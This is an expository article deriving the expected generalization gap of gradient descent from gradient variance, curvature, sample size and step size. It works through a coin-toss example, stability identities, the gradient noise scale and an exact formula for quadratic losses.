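# The generalization gap of gradient descent, computed from gradient and Hessian statistics

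## Why training loss underestimates population loss

The generalization gap is the difference between a model's average loss on new data and its average loss on the data used to fit it. A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction is, such as the squared error of a forecast or the negative log-probability that a language model assigned to the word that came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the average loss on a finite set of examples is small, but the average loss on new examples is usually larger.

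Practitioners mostly measure the generalization gap by evaluating the finished model on held-out data. The gap is created by the fitting procedure itself, and for gradient descent, which trains almost all deep learning models, theorists can also calculate its expected size from a few statistics: how much the gradient varies between examples, the curvature of the loss, the number of examples, and the step size. The calculation depends on distinguishing parameters fixed before seeing the data from parameters that an algorithm computed from it.

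### Definitions, with a coin

Let $z$ be one example, $w$ the parameter vector and $\ell(w,z)$ the loss of $w$ on $z$. The training set $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ consists of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. For example, suppose we toss a fair coin with 0 on one side and 2 on the other. The model is a single number $w$ that predicts the next toss, with loss $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$, and the training set consists of two tosses.

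| Quantity | Definition | In the coin example |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | $L_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_i \ell(w,z_i)$ | at $w=0$ with tosses (0, 2): $(0+2)/2=1$ |
| Population loss | $L(w)=\mathbb{E}_z\,\ell(w,z)$ | $\tfrac12(w-1)^2+\tfrac12$, so 1 at $w=0$ |
| Generalization gap | $L(w)-L_S(w)$ | at $w=0$ with tosses (0, 0): $1-0=1$ |
| Per-example gradient | $g(w,z)=\nabla_w\ell(w,z)$ | $w-z$, so 0 or −2 at $w=0$ |
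| Mean gradient | $G(w)=\mathbb{E}_z\,g(w,z)$ | $w-1$, so −1 at $w=0$ |
| Gradient covariance | $\Sigma(w)=\mathbb{E}_z\,(g-G)(g-G)^\top$ | a single number, 1, at every $w$ |
| Hessian | $H(w)=\nabla^2L(w)$ | 1 at every $w$ |
| Learning rate | $\eta$ in the update $w\leftarrow w-\eta\nabla L_S(w)$ | with $\eta=0.1$ and tosses (0, 2), $w$ moves from 0 to 0.1 |

In a model with many parameters, $\Sigma$ is a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, and its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is the total variance of the per-example gradient. Averaging the gradient over $n$ independent examples leaves its mean at $G$ and shrinks its covariance to $\Sigma/n$. The coin's $\Sigma$ is the same everywhere, but Roberts (2018), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, stresses that in real models $\Sigma$ changes with the parameters and is far larger in some directions than in others.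 The Hessian also varies by direction. Moving 0.1 away from a minimum raises the loss by $\tfrac12\cdot100\cdot0.1^2=0.5$ in a direction where the curvature is 100, but by only 0.005 where it is 1.

Names for these quantities vary across the literature. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) call population loss "risk" and training loss "empirical risk", and they warn that the gap is also called "generalization error" and "excess risk". They also point out that, by definition, population loss equals training loss plus the gap. When a large network has nearly zero training loss, the gap is therefore almost all of its population loss.

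### Fixed parameters and fitted parameters

Two tosses have four equally likely outcomes. The second column below lists the training loss when $w=0$ is chosen before the tosses. The remaining columns are for choosing $w$ after the tosses to minimize the training loss, which makes $w$ the average of the two tosses.

| Tosses | Training loss at fixed $w=0$ | Fitted $w$ | Its training loss | Its population loss | Gap at fitted $w$ |
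|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | | ¼ | ¾ | ½ |

At the fixed $w=0$, the training loss is sometimes below the population loss of 1 and sometimes above it, but its average over training sets is exactly 1. More generally, training loss is an unbiased estimate of population loss at any $w$ chosen without reference to $S$, because each term of the training average has expectation $L(w)$.

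The fitted procedure also returns $w=0$, but only when both tosses are 0, the one dataset where $w=0$ has zero loss. On the datasets where $w=0$ would have a loss of 1 or 2, it returns a different $w$. Because the procedure selects $w$ to fit each dataset, the training loss averages ¼, while the population loss averages ¾.

Roberts accounts for the gap by calling the training set "a biased estimator of the average loss". The bias arises because the parameters were computed from that same set. A random sample is an unbiased estimator of the loss of any model chosen independently of it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the same distinction, noting that the gap has mean zero for a fixed $w$ but not when $w$ was selected using the sample on which the loss is measured. Held-out data therefore stays unbiased only while nobody uses it to choose anything about the model.

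For gradient descent, the dependence begins with the first update, which opens an expected gap proportional to $\eta\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$. This expectation is an average over possible draws of the dataset. Full-batch gradient descent from a given starting point is deterministic once the dataset is fixed, but Roberts treats it as a random process because the dataset is itself a random draw.

### The expected gap as a covariance

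If selection is the cause, there should be a formula with selection visible in it. Gomez-Uribe (2022), in *Studying Generalization Through Data Averaging*, supplies one. Let $p(w\mid S)$ be the probability density of the parameters that the algorithm produces from dataset $S$; it may spread over many values because of random initialization or the random order of the data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]=-\int \mathrm{Cov}_S\big(p(w\mid S),\,L_S(w)\big)\,dw .$$

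The identity follows from writing the expected training loss as $\int\mathbb{E}_S[p(w\mid S)\,L_S(w)]\,dw$. At each $w$, the mean of the product is the product of the means plus the covariance. The product of the means, $\mathbb{E}_S[p(w\mid S)]\cdot L(w)$, integrates to the expected population loss, so the expected training loss equals the expected population loss plus the integral of the covariance. The derivation does not assume gradient descent, a smooth loss or a large sample.

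For a fixed setting $w$, the training loss varies with the dataset and is sometimes lower than the population loss. If the algorithm is more likely to produce $w$ on those datasets, the covariance is negative and $w$ contributes to a positive gap. In the coin example, the algorithm produces $w=0$ on one dataset in four, where its training loss is 0 instead of its average of 1, so its covariance is −¼. By symmetry, $w=2$ also has a covariance of −¼. The setting $w=1$ has a training loss of ½ on every dataset, so its covariance is zero. The covariances sum to −½, so the gap is ½, as in the table.

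A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so Gomez-Uribe also obtains an upper bound on the size of the gap. The first factor is how much the training loss at $w$ fluctuates between datasets, which falls as $1/\sqrt n$, and the second is how much the algorithm's output distribution shifts. For the coin, the bound is 0.61 and the true value is 0.5. For a deterministic algorithm with continuous parameters, the identity still holds but the bound is infinite, because $p(w\mid S)$ is an infinitely narrow spike with no finite standard deviation.

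### The expected gap as the effect of one swap

A second identity gives the same quantity without any distribution over parameters. Write $A(S)$ for the parameters that the algorithm computes from $S$. Draw a fresh example $z_i'$ and let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with $z_i'$ in place of $z_i$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S),z_i')-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z_i')\big].$$

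Both terms measure the loss on the same example, $z_i'$. In the first term, the model was not trained on $z_i'$, so the average is the expected population loss. In the second term, $z_i'$ was in the training set. Because $z_i$ and $z_i'$ come from the same distribution, the loss on $z_i'$ of a model trained on $S^{(i)}$ has the same distribution as the loss on $z_i$ of a model trained on $S$, so the average over $i$ is the expected training loss. Hardt and Recht, who prove the identity this way, call the right-hand side the "average stability" of the algorithm. The expected gap is therefore the average amount by which including an example in the training set lowers the loss on that example. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives the equally exact reverse statement that replacing a training example with a new one raises the loss on the removed example by the expected gap,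 on average.

If the training tosses are (0, 0) and a fresh toss is 2, the fitted prediction is 0 and its loss on the fresh toss is 2. Replacing one of the zeros with the fresh toss moves the prediction to 1 and lowers that loss to ½, a drop of 1½. By symmetry, tosses (2, 2) with a fresh toss of 0 give the same drop. In every other combination, the swap lowers the loss by ½ or leaves it unchanged. The average drop over all combinations is again ½.

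For small changes, the swap changes the loss on an example by the inner product of the parameter change that the example causes and the negative gradient of its loss. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) describes the bias as each example's "self-influence" for this reason. The bias is large when both vectors are long and point the same way, so that an example moves the parameters in the direction that reduces its own loss.

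Leaving an example out is often more convenient than replacing it, but the equality then holds only approximately. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Yang and Chaudhari, 2025) compares the loss on $z_i$ of a model trained without $z_i$ with that of a model trained on all the examples. It shows that the expected difference lies between the expected gaps at $n$ and $n-1$ examples if the gap is non-negative and, as data is added, population loss does not rise and training loss does not fall. For two tosses, the leave-one-out difference is ¾, which lies between the gaps of ½ for two examples and 1 for one. The replace-one identity requires only that the examples be drawn independently from one distribution.

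### When the expected gap cannot be negative

Neither identity fixes the sign. For an algorithm that finds an exact minimizer $w_S$ of the training loss, a short argument does. Pick any fixed $w$. By definition $L_S(w_S)\le L_S(w)$ on every dataset, and averaging over datasets gives $\mathbb{E}[L_S(w_S)]\le L(w)$. This is true of every $w$, including the best one, so

$$\mathbb{E}[L_S(w_S)]\;\le\;\min_w L(w)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[L(w_S)].$$

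Expected training loss is below the best achievable population loss, and the fitted model's population loss is above it. In the coin example, these three losses are ¼, ½ and ¾, respectively. Iyengar and colleagues get the same result from Jensen's inequality. In operations research this is called the "optimizer's curse", which *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) attributes to random sampling. The gap between expected training loss and the best achievable population loss shrinks steadily as the sample grows, though *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) reports numerical cases in which it shrinks slowly and still matters at large sample sizes.

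The argument still holds with a weight penalty, because a penalty that does not depend on the data cancels in the difference between the two losses. If a run stops within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its expected gap is still at least $-\varepsilon$.

Beyond that there is no general guarantee. An algorithm that ignores its data has an expected gap of zero, and an artificial one that predicts 2 minus the average toss has an expected gap of −½. Iyengar and colleagues study a less artificial case, procedures that fit a probability model by one criterion and then choose the best decision under the fitted model, and note that the bias can in general have either sign. The proof also does not cover gradient descent that stops well short of a minimum. Yang and Chaudhari assume non-negativity for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and cite exact minimization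 as the case where it is known to hold. Gomez-Uribe looked for a general proof that the average gap is positive without finding one. His result covers output distributions of Boltzmann form, in which probability falls off exponentially with an "effective potential", and it concerns the gap in that potential.

### One run is not the average

The results above concern averages over datasets, but a practitioner has only one dataset. Even at fixed parameters, where the expected gap is zero, the gap varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation equal to that of the single-example loss divided by $\sqrt n$. For a classifier chosen independently of the sample and scored by its error rate, Hardt and Recht derive from Hoeffding's inequality that, with probability $1-\delta$, the true error rate exceeds the observed one by at most $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. At 95% confidence, this bound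 is about 4 percentage points for a thousand examples and half a point for fifty thousand.

In a small model this noise can be much larger than the bias. If we replace the coin with a standard normal variable and fit its mean from 100 draws, the expected gap is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 0.07, so the training loss is higher than the population loss in roughly four datasets out of ten. If we instead fit the means of 10,000 such independent variables from 100 joint draws and add up the losses, the expected gap grows in proportion to the number of parameters, to 100, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, to about 7. A negative gap is then practically impossible.

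## The gap created by one gradient descent step

The expected gap is zero before training and becomes nonzero with the first update. Roberts calculated the expected gap after this update as a step toward comparing full-batch gradient descent with minibatch SGD. He presented the paper at a NeurIPS workshop in 2018 and reposted it in 2021.

### Updating on one batch and measuring the loss on another

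Take two batches of examples, which may overlap. Batch $B$ supplies the gradient for the update, and batch $A$ is where we measure the loss. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the average gradients over the two batches at the starting parameters $w$. The update moves the parameters by $-\eta g_B$. To first order, the change in a loss is its gradient times the displacement, so

$$L_A(w-\eta g_B)-L_A(w)=-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B+O(\eta^2).$$

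To average this over random draws of the data, write the inner product as a sum over pairs of examples:

$$g_A\cdot g_B=\frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}g_a\cdot g_b .$$

If $a$ and $b$ are different examples, their gradients are independent, and the expected product is $|G|^2$, the squared length of the mean gradient. If $a$ and $b$ are the same example, the product is the squared length of a single gradient. Its expectation is $|G|^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, because a variance is the mean square minus the squared mean. Of the $|A||B|$ pairs, $|A\cap B|$ match an example with itself. Therefore

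$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L_A]=-\eta\left[|G|^2+\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A||B|}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma\right]+O(\eta^2).$$

For two batches of 100 examples, the factor in front of $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is 1/100 if the batches are identical, 1/500 if they share 20 examples, and zero if they share none.

Roberts obtains the formula by treating the batch gradients as Gaussian, which the central limit theorem justifies for large batches. The pair-counting argument, which *Notes on "SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error"* gives in full, uses only means and variances, so the formula holds for batches of any size and for any gradient distribution with finite variance.

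### The training set and a test set

In full-batch gradient descent, $B$ is the whole training set. To get the change in training loss, let $A$ be the training set too. The overlap is then $n$, and the factor is $n/n^2=1/n$. To get the change in population loss, let $A$ be a test set that shares no examples with the training set, which makes the factor zero whatever the size of the test set. To first order in $\eta$,

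$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L_S]=-\eta\left(|G|^2+\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{n}\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta L]=-\eta|G|^2,$$

and the difference is the growth of the expected gap:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\,\text{gap}]=\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{n}.$$

Suppose $|G|^2=0.04$, $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma=50$, $n=1000$ and $\eta=0.1$. Then $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n=0.05$. On average, the training loss falls by $0.1\times(0.04+0.05)=0.009$ and the population loss falls by $0.1\times0.04=0.004$, so the gap grows by 0.005. More than half of the improvement on the training set does not carry over to new data, even though the model has taken only one step and used each example once.

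The $|G|^2$ term cancels from the gap because a move along the mean gradient lowers the loss equally on training examples and new ones. The remaining gap comes from the effect of each training example's gradient on that example's own loss. This effect is proportional to the step size $\eta$, to each example's weight $1/n$ in the average gradient, and to $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, which measures how much the gradient varies across examples.

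The swap identity from the previous section gives the same result. Replacing training example $z_i$ with a fresh example $z_i'$ shifts the updated parameters by $-\frac{\eta}{n}(g_i'-g_i)$. To first order, this shift lowers the loss on $z_i'$ by $\frac{\eta}{n}\,g_i'\cdot(g_i'-g_i)$. The inner product has expectation $(|G|^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)-|G|^2=\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, so the expected decrease is $\frac{\eta}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$.

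Roberts points out two limits in which the gap vanishes. As $n$ goes to infinity, the training set reproduces the whole distribution and its average gradient becomes $G$. If the gradient variance is zero, every example gives the same gradient, so even a training set of one example produces the same update as the whole population. The loss does not have to be small in either case.

We can check this exactly with the coin from the previous section. One step from $w=0$ with $\eta=0.1$ on two tosses moves $w$ to a tenth of the average toss.

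| Tosses | $w$ after the step | Training loss | Population loss | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 0.2 | 1.62 | 0.82 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Average | | 0.8575 | 0.9075 | 0 | 0.05 |

Since $\Sigma=1$ and $n=2$, the formula gives $0.1\times1/2=0.05$, as in the table. The formula is exact for the coin at every learning rate. At $\eta=1$, a single step reaches the average of the two tosses, which minimizes the training loss, and the formula gives the gap of ½ found earlier for the fitted model.

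All of the growth in the table comes from the dataset (2, 2), so one run can differ from the average. Let $e=g_S-G$ be the sampling error of the training gradient. For a given dataset, the gap changes by $\eta(|e|^2+G\cdot e)$ to first order. The $|e|^2$ part is never negative, but $G\cdot e$ can have either sign and averages to zero. Roberts raises the question of whether the change in the gap stays close to its average, but omits the calculation. If $e$ is Gaussian, the answer depends on how many directions share the variance. In the numerical example, if all the variance lies along $G$, the standard deviation of the change is 0.0084, larger than the mean of 0.005. If the variance is spread evenly over 10,000 directions, the standard deviation is only 0.00008, and practically every dataset produces close to the average growth.

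### How much of the improvement carries over

The gap matters more when it is large compared with the improvement in population loss. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, derive the same growth of the gap and define the "one-step generalization ratio", the expected fall in test loss divided by the expected fall in training loss. In the notation used here, it equals

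$$\frac{|G|^2}{|G|^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n}=\frac{1}{1+\mathcal B/n},\qquad \mathcal B=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{|G|^2}.$$

$\mathcal B$ is the simplified form of the "gradient noise scale", which *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) introduced to predict how large a batch can usefully be. When the training set has $\mathcal B$ examples, half of the first-order improvement in training loss carries over to new data. In the numerical example, $\mathcal B$ is 1250 and $n$ is 1000, so 4/9 of the improvement carries over.

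Both quantities in $\mathcal B$ can be measured by comparing gradients at two batch sizes. Setting $A=B$ in the overlap formula gives the expected squared length of a batch gradient, $|G|^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/|B|$. In the example, this is 0.54 for batches of 100 and 0.09 for batches of 1000, and solving the two equations gives $|G|^2=0.04$ and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma=50$. When many processors share a batch, each processor's own gradient is the small-batch gradient and their average is the large-batch gradient, so the measurement adds almost no computation.

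*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method in 433 training runs and published both quantities separately. The noise scale reached about a million tokens for GPT-style language models, tens of thousands of images for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and hundreds of images for image diffusion models. The language models trained on 20 billion tokens. With a noise scale of a million tokens, one full-batch step on that much text would increase the gap by only 1/20,000 of the fall in population loss. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a full-batch step there would increase the gap by about as much as the population loss falls.

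These comparisons are rough because the runs used AdamW and much smaller batches, and the measured noise scale of a language model varied nearly tenfold with the learning rate. The classifiers also passed over the same images 200 times, so the measurements give the mean gradient on the training images, which can differ from the population gradient once the model has fitted those images.

The training gradients also give an unbiased estimate of the improvement on new data. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) averages $g_a\cdot g_b$ over pairs of different examples. This average has expectation $|G|^2$ because it leaves out the self-pairs, which would add $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$. Litman and Guo prove that, to first order, $\eta$ times this average is also the leave-one-out improvement, meaning the fall in loss on an example after a step that used only the others.

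Because $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is a sum over parameters, the gap splits into one contribution per parameter. Updating parameter $j$ lowers the population loss by $\eta G_j^2$ and adds $\eta\Sigma_{jj}/n$ to the gap. Liu and colleagues call $G_j^2/\Sigma_{jj}$ the parameter's gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR). When this ratio is below $1/n$, updating the parameter increases the gap by more than it lowers the population loss.

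An optimizer can use these differences by giving each parameter its own step size. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) repeats the derivation for an update that multiplies the gradient of parameter $j$ by a factor $p_j$. If the factors do not depend on the training set, the gap is expected to grow by $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_j p_j\Sigma_{jj}$. Roberts suggests multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $\Sigma$, which slows learning in directions where the gradients fluctuate strongly. For a fixed inverse, the gap then grows by $\eta d/n$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, regardless of how the variance was originally distributed. He writes that the method appears to work "rather well" but gives no data.

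### The next order in the learning rate

The first-order formula uses the gradient variance at the start of the step, but the variance may change along the way. Roberts omits the next-order terms for brevity. To find them for one step, keep the $\eta^2$ terms in both expansions, with $H_S$ as the Hessian of the training loss:

$$\Delta L_S=-\eta|g_S|^2+\tfrac12\eta^2 g_S^\top H_S\,g_S,\qquad \Delta L=-\eta\,G\cdot g_S+\tfrac12\eta^2 g_S^\top H\,g_S .$$

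Subtracting gives

$$\Delta\,\text{gap}=\eta\,g_S\cdot(g_S-G)-\tfrac12\eta^2\,g_S^\top(H_S-H)\,g_S .$$

The $\eta$ term averages to $\eta\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$, as before. In the $\eta^2$ term, $H_S-H$ has mean zero, so it contributes only through its correlation with the gradient. Substitute $g_S=G+e$ and expand:

$$g_S^\top(H_S-H)g_S=G^\top(H_S-H)G+2\,G^\top(H_S-H)e+e^\top(H_S-H)e .$$

The part with two factors of $G$ averages to zero. The part with two factors of $e$ involves three sampling errors multiplied together, and for independent examples its average is of order $1/n^2$. That leaves the cross term. Let $g$ and $h$ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one example. Averaging over $n$ independent examples divides their covariance by $n$, so

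$$\mathbb{E}[(H_S-H)e]=\frac1n\big(\mathbb{E}[hg]-HG\big)=\frac{1}{2n}\nabla\big(\mathbb{E}|g|^2-|G|^2\big)=\frac{1}{2n}\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma .$$

The middle equality uses the identity $hg=\tfrac12\nabla|g|^2$, which also holds for the means, $HG=\tfrac12\nabla|G|^2$. Putting the pieces together,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\,\text{gap}]=\frac{\eta}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma-\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,G\cdot\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma+O\!\left(\frac{\eta^2}{n^2}\right)+O(\eta^3).$$

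On average, the step moves the parameters by $-\eta G$, which changes $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ by about $-\eta\,G\cdot\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$. The correction adds half of this change to the starting value, so to this order the gap grows by $\eta/n$ times the average gradient variance along the step. If $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ falls from 50 to 45 in the numerical example, its average is 47.5 and the gap grows by 0.00475 instead of 0.005. If the variance rises along the step, the gap grows by more than the first-order formula gives.

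For the coin, the correction is zero because every toss has the same Hessian. It can be nonzero when examples differ in curvature. For example, let the loss be $\tfrac12sw^2$, where $s$ is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and start at $w=1$. Then $G=w$ and $\Sigma=w^2$, so initially $G=1$, $\Sigma=1$ and the slope of $\Sigma$ is 2. The two terms give an expected gap of $\frac{\eta}{n}(1-\eta)$, which is exact for this model. At $\eta=0.1$, the gap is 10% below the first-order value. The correction may be larger in neural networks, since Roberts remarks that the derivative of $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ tends to become very large during training, though he shows no measurements.

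### Why population loss can rise

Curvature also affects the two losses in a way that cancels from the gap. McCandlish and colleagues expand the population loss to second order for a step on a random batch. With the whole training set as the batch,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L]=-\eta|G|^2+\tfrac12\eta^2\left(G^\top HG+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{n}\right).$$

Here $G^\top HG$ is $|G|^2$ times the curvature along the mean gradient. The $\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)/n$ term measures how much the sampling error in the step raises the loss, and it is larger when the error lies in strongly curved directions. The training loss contains the same $\eta^2$ expression, plus the variance correction derived above.

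If the curvature in the numerical example is $c$ in every direction and for every example, the variance stays constant and the shared term is $\tfrac12\times0.01\times c\times(0.04+0.05)=0.00045c$.

| Curvature $c$ | Change in training loss | Change in population loss | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.00900 | −0.00400 | +0.005 |
| 5 | −0.00675 | −0.00175 | +0.005 |
| 10 | −0.00450 | +0.00050 | +0.005 |
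| 20 | 0 | +0.00500 | +0.005 |

For curvatures between about 8.9 and 20, one step lowers the training loss but raises the population loss. A practitioner who looked only at the training loss would have no reason to reduce the learning rate.

For a given curvature, the expansion also gives the learning rate that lowers population loss the most. McCandlish and colleagues show that sampling error divides this rate by $1+\mathcal B/n$ when the curvature is equal in all directions, and that a learning rate more than twice this reduced value can raise population loss. For $c=10$, the best rate would be 0.1 if we knew $G$ exactly. With 1000 examples it is 0.044, and any rate above 0.089 raises the population loss on average, although the training loss still falls at rates up to 0.2.

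### Assumptions and experimental tests

The derivation assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the test examples. Otherwise the expected product for two different examples is not $|G|^2$. For instance, if a training set of 1000 consists of 500 distinct examples, each appearing twice, the gap grows by $\eta\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/500$, twice the value the formula gives for $n=1000$. The loss must also be smooth enough for a Taylor expansion, and the step must be small enough that the omitted terms are negligible.

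The formula's most restrictive assumption is that the starting parameters are independent of the training set. This holds for a random initialization and for every step of a run that never reuses an example. *Notes on "SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error"* stresses that the argument fails once training reuses data, because gradients on the training set and on new data no longer have the same distribution.

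Roberts's paper reports no experiments, but Liu and colleagues tested the equivalent formula for the one-step generalization ratio. They trained small convolutional networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, using full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. They varied the network's width, the number of examples from 1000 to 15,000, and the share of randomly changed labels from zero to a half. For each configuration, they trained from the same initialization on ten random training sets separately, to average over datasets. Early in training, the measured ratios were close to those calculated from gradient means and variances. After 2500 epochs, the measured ratios were more scattered around the calculated ones but still strongly correlated with them.

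The fit was less close on the CIFAR-10 images, even at the start. Liu and colleagues suspect batch normalization layers, because these rescale their inputs with running averages that change during training but aren't part of the gradient update. In a small regression problem with 100 training sets per configuration, prediction and measurement agreed closely at first, but the predicted ratio had dropped well below its early values by convergence. As the training gradient shrinks towards zero, the formula divides the gradient variance by an ever smaller number. The earliest comparison on MNIST comes after 20 epochs, or 20 steps on the same data. The agreement there therefore indicates that the formula tolerates a little dependence on the training set when the steps are small.

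Language models trained in a single pass come closer to the independence assumption, since each batch is new when the model reaches it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister et al., 2024) studied the first pass of Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It compared the change in log-likelihood on sampled training sequences with the change on held-out sequences over the same period. The difference estimates how much training on a sequence improved the model's prediction of that sequence, beyond its general progress. This difference was larger in larger models. It also correlated with the learning rate over the schedule, consistent with the factor $\eta$ in the formula. However, the saved checkpoints were 1000 steps apart, so for most sequences the model had taken hundreds of further updates before the measurement. The gradient variance may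 also have changed between checkpoints.

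## Many steps: how curvature limits the growth of the gap

The first step of full-batch gradient descent creates an expected gap of $\eta\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$. If every later step added the same amount, the gap after $t$ steps would be $\eta t\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$. For the coin with two tosses and $\eta=0.1$, the gap would then be 5 after 100 steps, but the gap at the minimum of the training loss is only ½.

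The rule fails because only the first step starts from parameters that are independent of the training set. The sampling error of the training gradient is $e=g_S-G$, where $G$ is the population gradient. To first order, each step increases the gap by $\eta(|e|^2+G\cdot e)$, with $e$ and $G$ evaluated at the current parameters. On the first step, $G\cdot e$ averages to zero. But the sampling error in that step also moves the parameters by $-\eta e$, which changes the population gradient by about $-\eta He$. If the loss curves upward, this change gives the population gradient a component opposite to the sampling error, so $G\cdot e$ becomes negative on average. At the minimum of the training loss, $G+e=0$, so $G\cdot e=-|e|^2$ and the gap stops growing.

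Roberts identifies the growing difference between training and test gradients as an important correction to his one-step formula, but does not calculate its size. We can calculate it exactly for a quadratic loss.

### The exact gap for a quadratic loss

Let the loss on one example be

$$\ell(w,z)=\tfrac12 w^\top Hw-b_z\cdot w+c_z .$$

The Hessian $H$ is the same for every example and at every $w$. Examples differ only in the vector $b_z$ and the constant $c_z$. The per-example gradient is $Hw-b_z$, so $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $b_z$, and neither $\Sigma$ nor $e$ depends on $w$.

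The training loss is lowest at $w_S=H^{-1}\bar b$, where $\bar b$ is the average of $b_z$ over the training set. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining displacement from $w_S$ by $I-\eta H$. After $t$ steps, the parameters have therefore moved by

$$w_t-w_0=\big[I-(I-\eta H)^t\big](w_S-w_0),\qquad w_S-w_0=-H^{-1}(G+e),$$

with $G$ taken at the starting point. Because the two losses have the same curvature, their difference is linear in $w$, and the move changes the gap by $-e\cdot(w_t-w_0)$. To average this over training sets, note that $G$ is fixed, $e$ has mean zero and $ee^\top$ has mean $\Sigma/n$. The result is

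$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]=\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\Big\{H^{-1}\big[I-(I-\eta H)^t\big]\Sigma\Big\}.$$

This formula is exact for any learning rate, number of steps and sample size, and it does not depend on the starting point. For $t=1$, the bracket is $\eta H$, which gives the one-step formula. For the coin, the gap is $\tfrac12[1-(1-\eta)^t]$. At $\eta=0.1$, this is 0.05 after one step and tends to ½ as $t$ grows.

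Writing the matrix power as a geometric sum shows what each step contributes:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\mathrm{tr}\big[(I-\eta H)^s\,\Sigma\big].$$

The linear rule leaves out the factor $(I-\eta H)^s$, the share of the original sampling error that remains in the training gradient after $s$ steps. The sum also applies to directions with zero curvature, where $H$ has no inverse.

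### One direction at a time

Choose axes along the eigenvectors of $H$. If direction $k$ has curvature $\lambda_k$ and gradient variance $\Sigma_{kk}$, it contributes

$$\frac{\Sigma_{kk}}{n\lambda_k}\big[1-(1-\eta\lambda_k)^t\big].$$

When $t$ is small, the bracket is close to $\eta\lambda_kt$, so the curvature cancels and leaves the linear rule, $\eta t\,\Sigma_{kk}/n$. The contribution reaches about 63% of its final value, $\Sigma_{kk}/(n\lambda_k)$, after $1/(\eta\lambda_k)$ steps and about 95% after $3/(\eta\lambda_k)$ steps. The final values sum over directions to $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}\Sigma)/n$, known in statistics as the Takeuchi information criterion.

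The simplest case is estimating a mean with loss $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$, for which $H=1$. Let $z$ have variance 1, so that $\Sigma=1$, and take $n=100$ and $\eta=0.1$. The expected gap after $t$ steps is then $0.01\,(1-0.9^t)$, which never exceeds 0.01. It is 0.001 after one step and 0.0065 after ten, whereas the linear rule gives 0.010 after ten.

The gap keeps growing for much longer in a flat direction. The table compares the mean-estimation example with two directions that have a hundredth of its curvature, again with $n=100$ and $\eta=0.1$.

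| Curvature | Gradient variance | Gap after 10 steps | After 1000 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0065 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0063 | 0.01 |

If the gradient variance is the same in both directions, the flat one ends with a gap a hundred times larger, because the parameters must move much further before the curvature cancels the sampling error. If the variance is proportional to the curvature, the gap has the same limit in both directions but approaches it more slowly in the flat one, so at any finite time the flat direction has overfitted less. We therefore cannot judge from curvature alone whether a flat direction is harmless.

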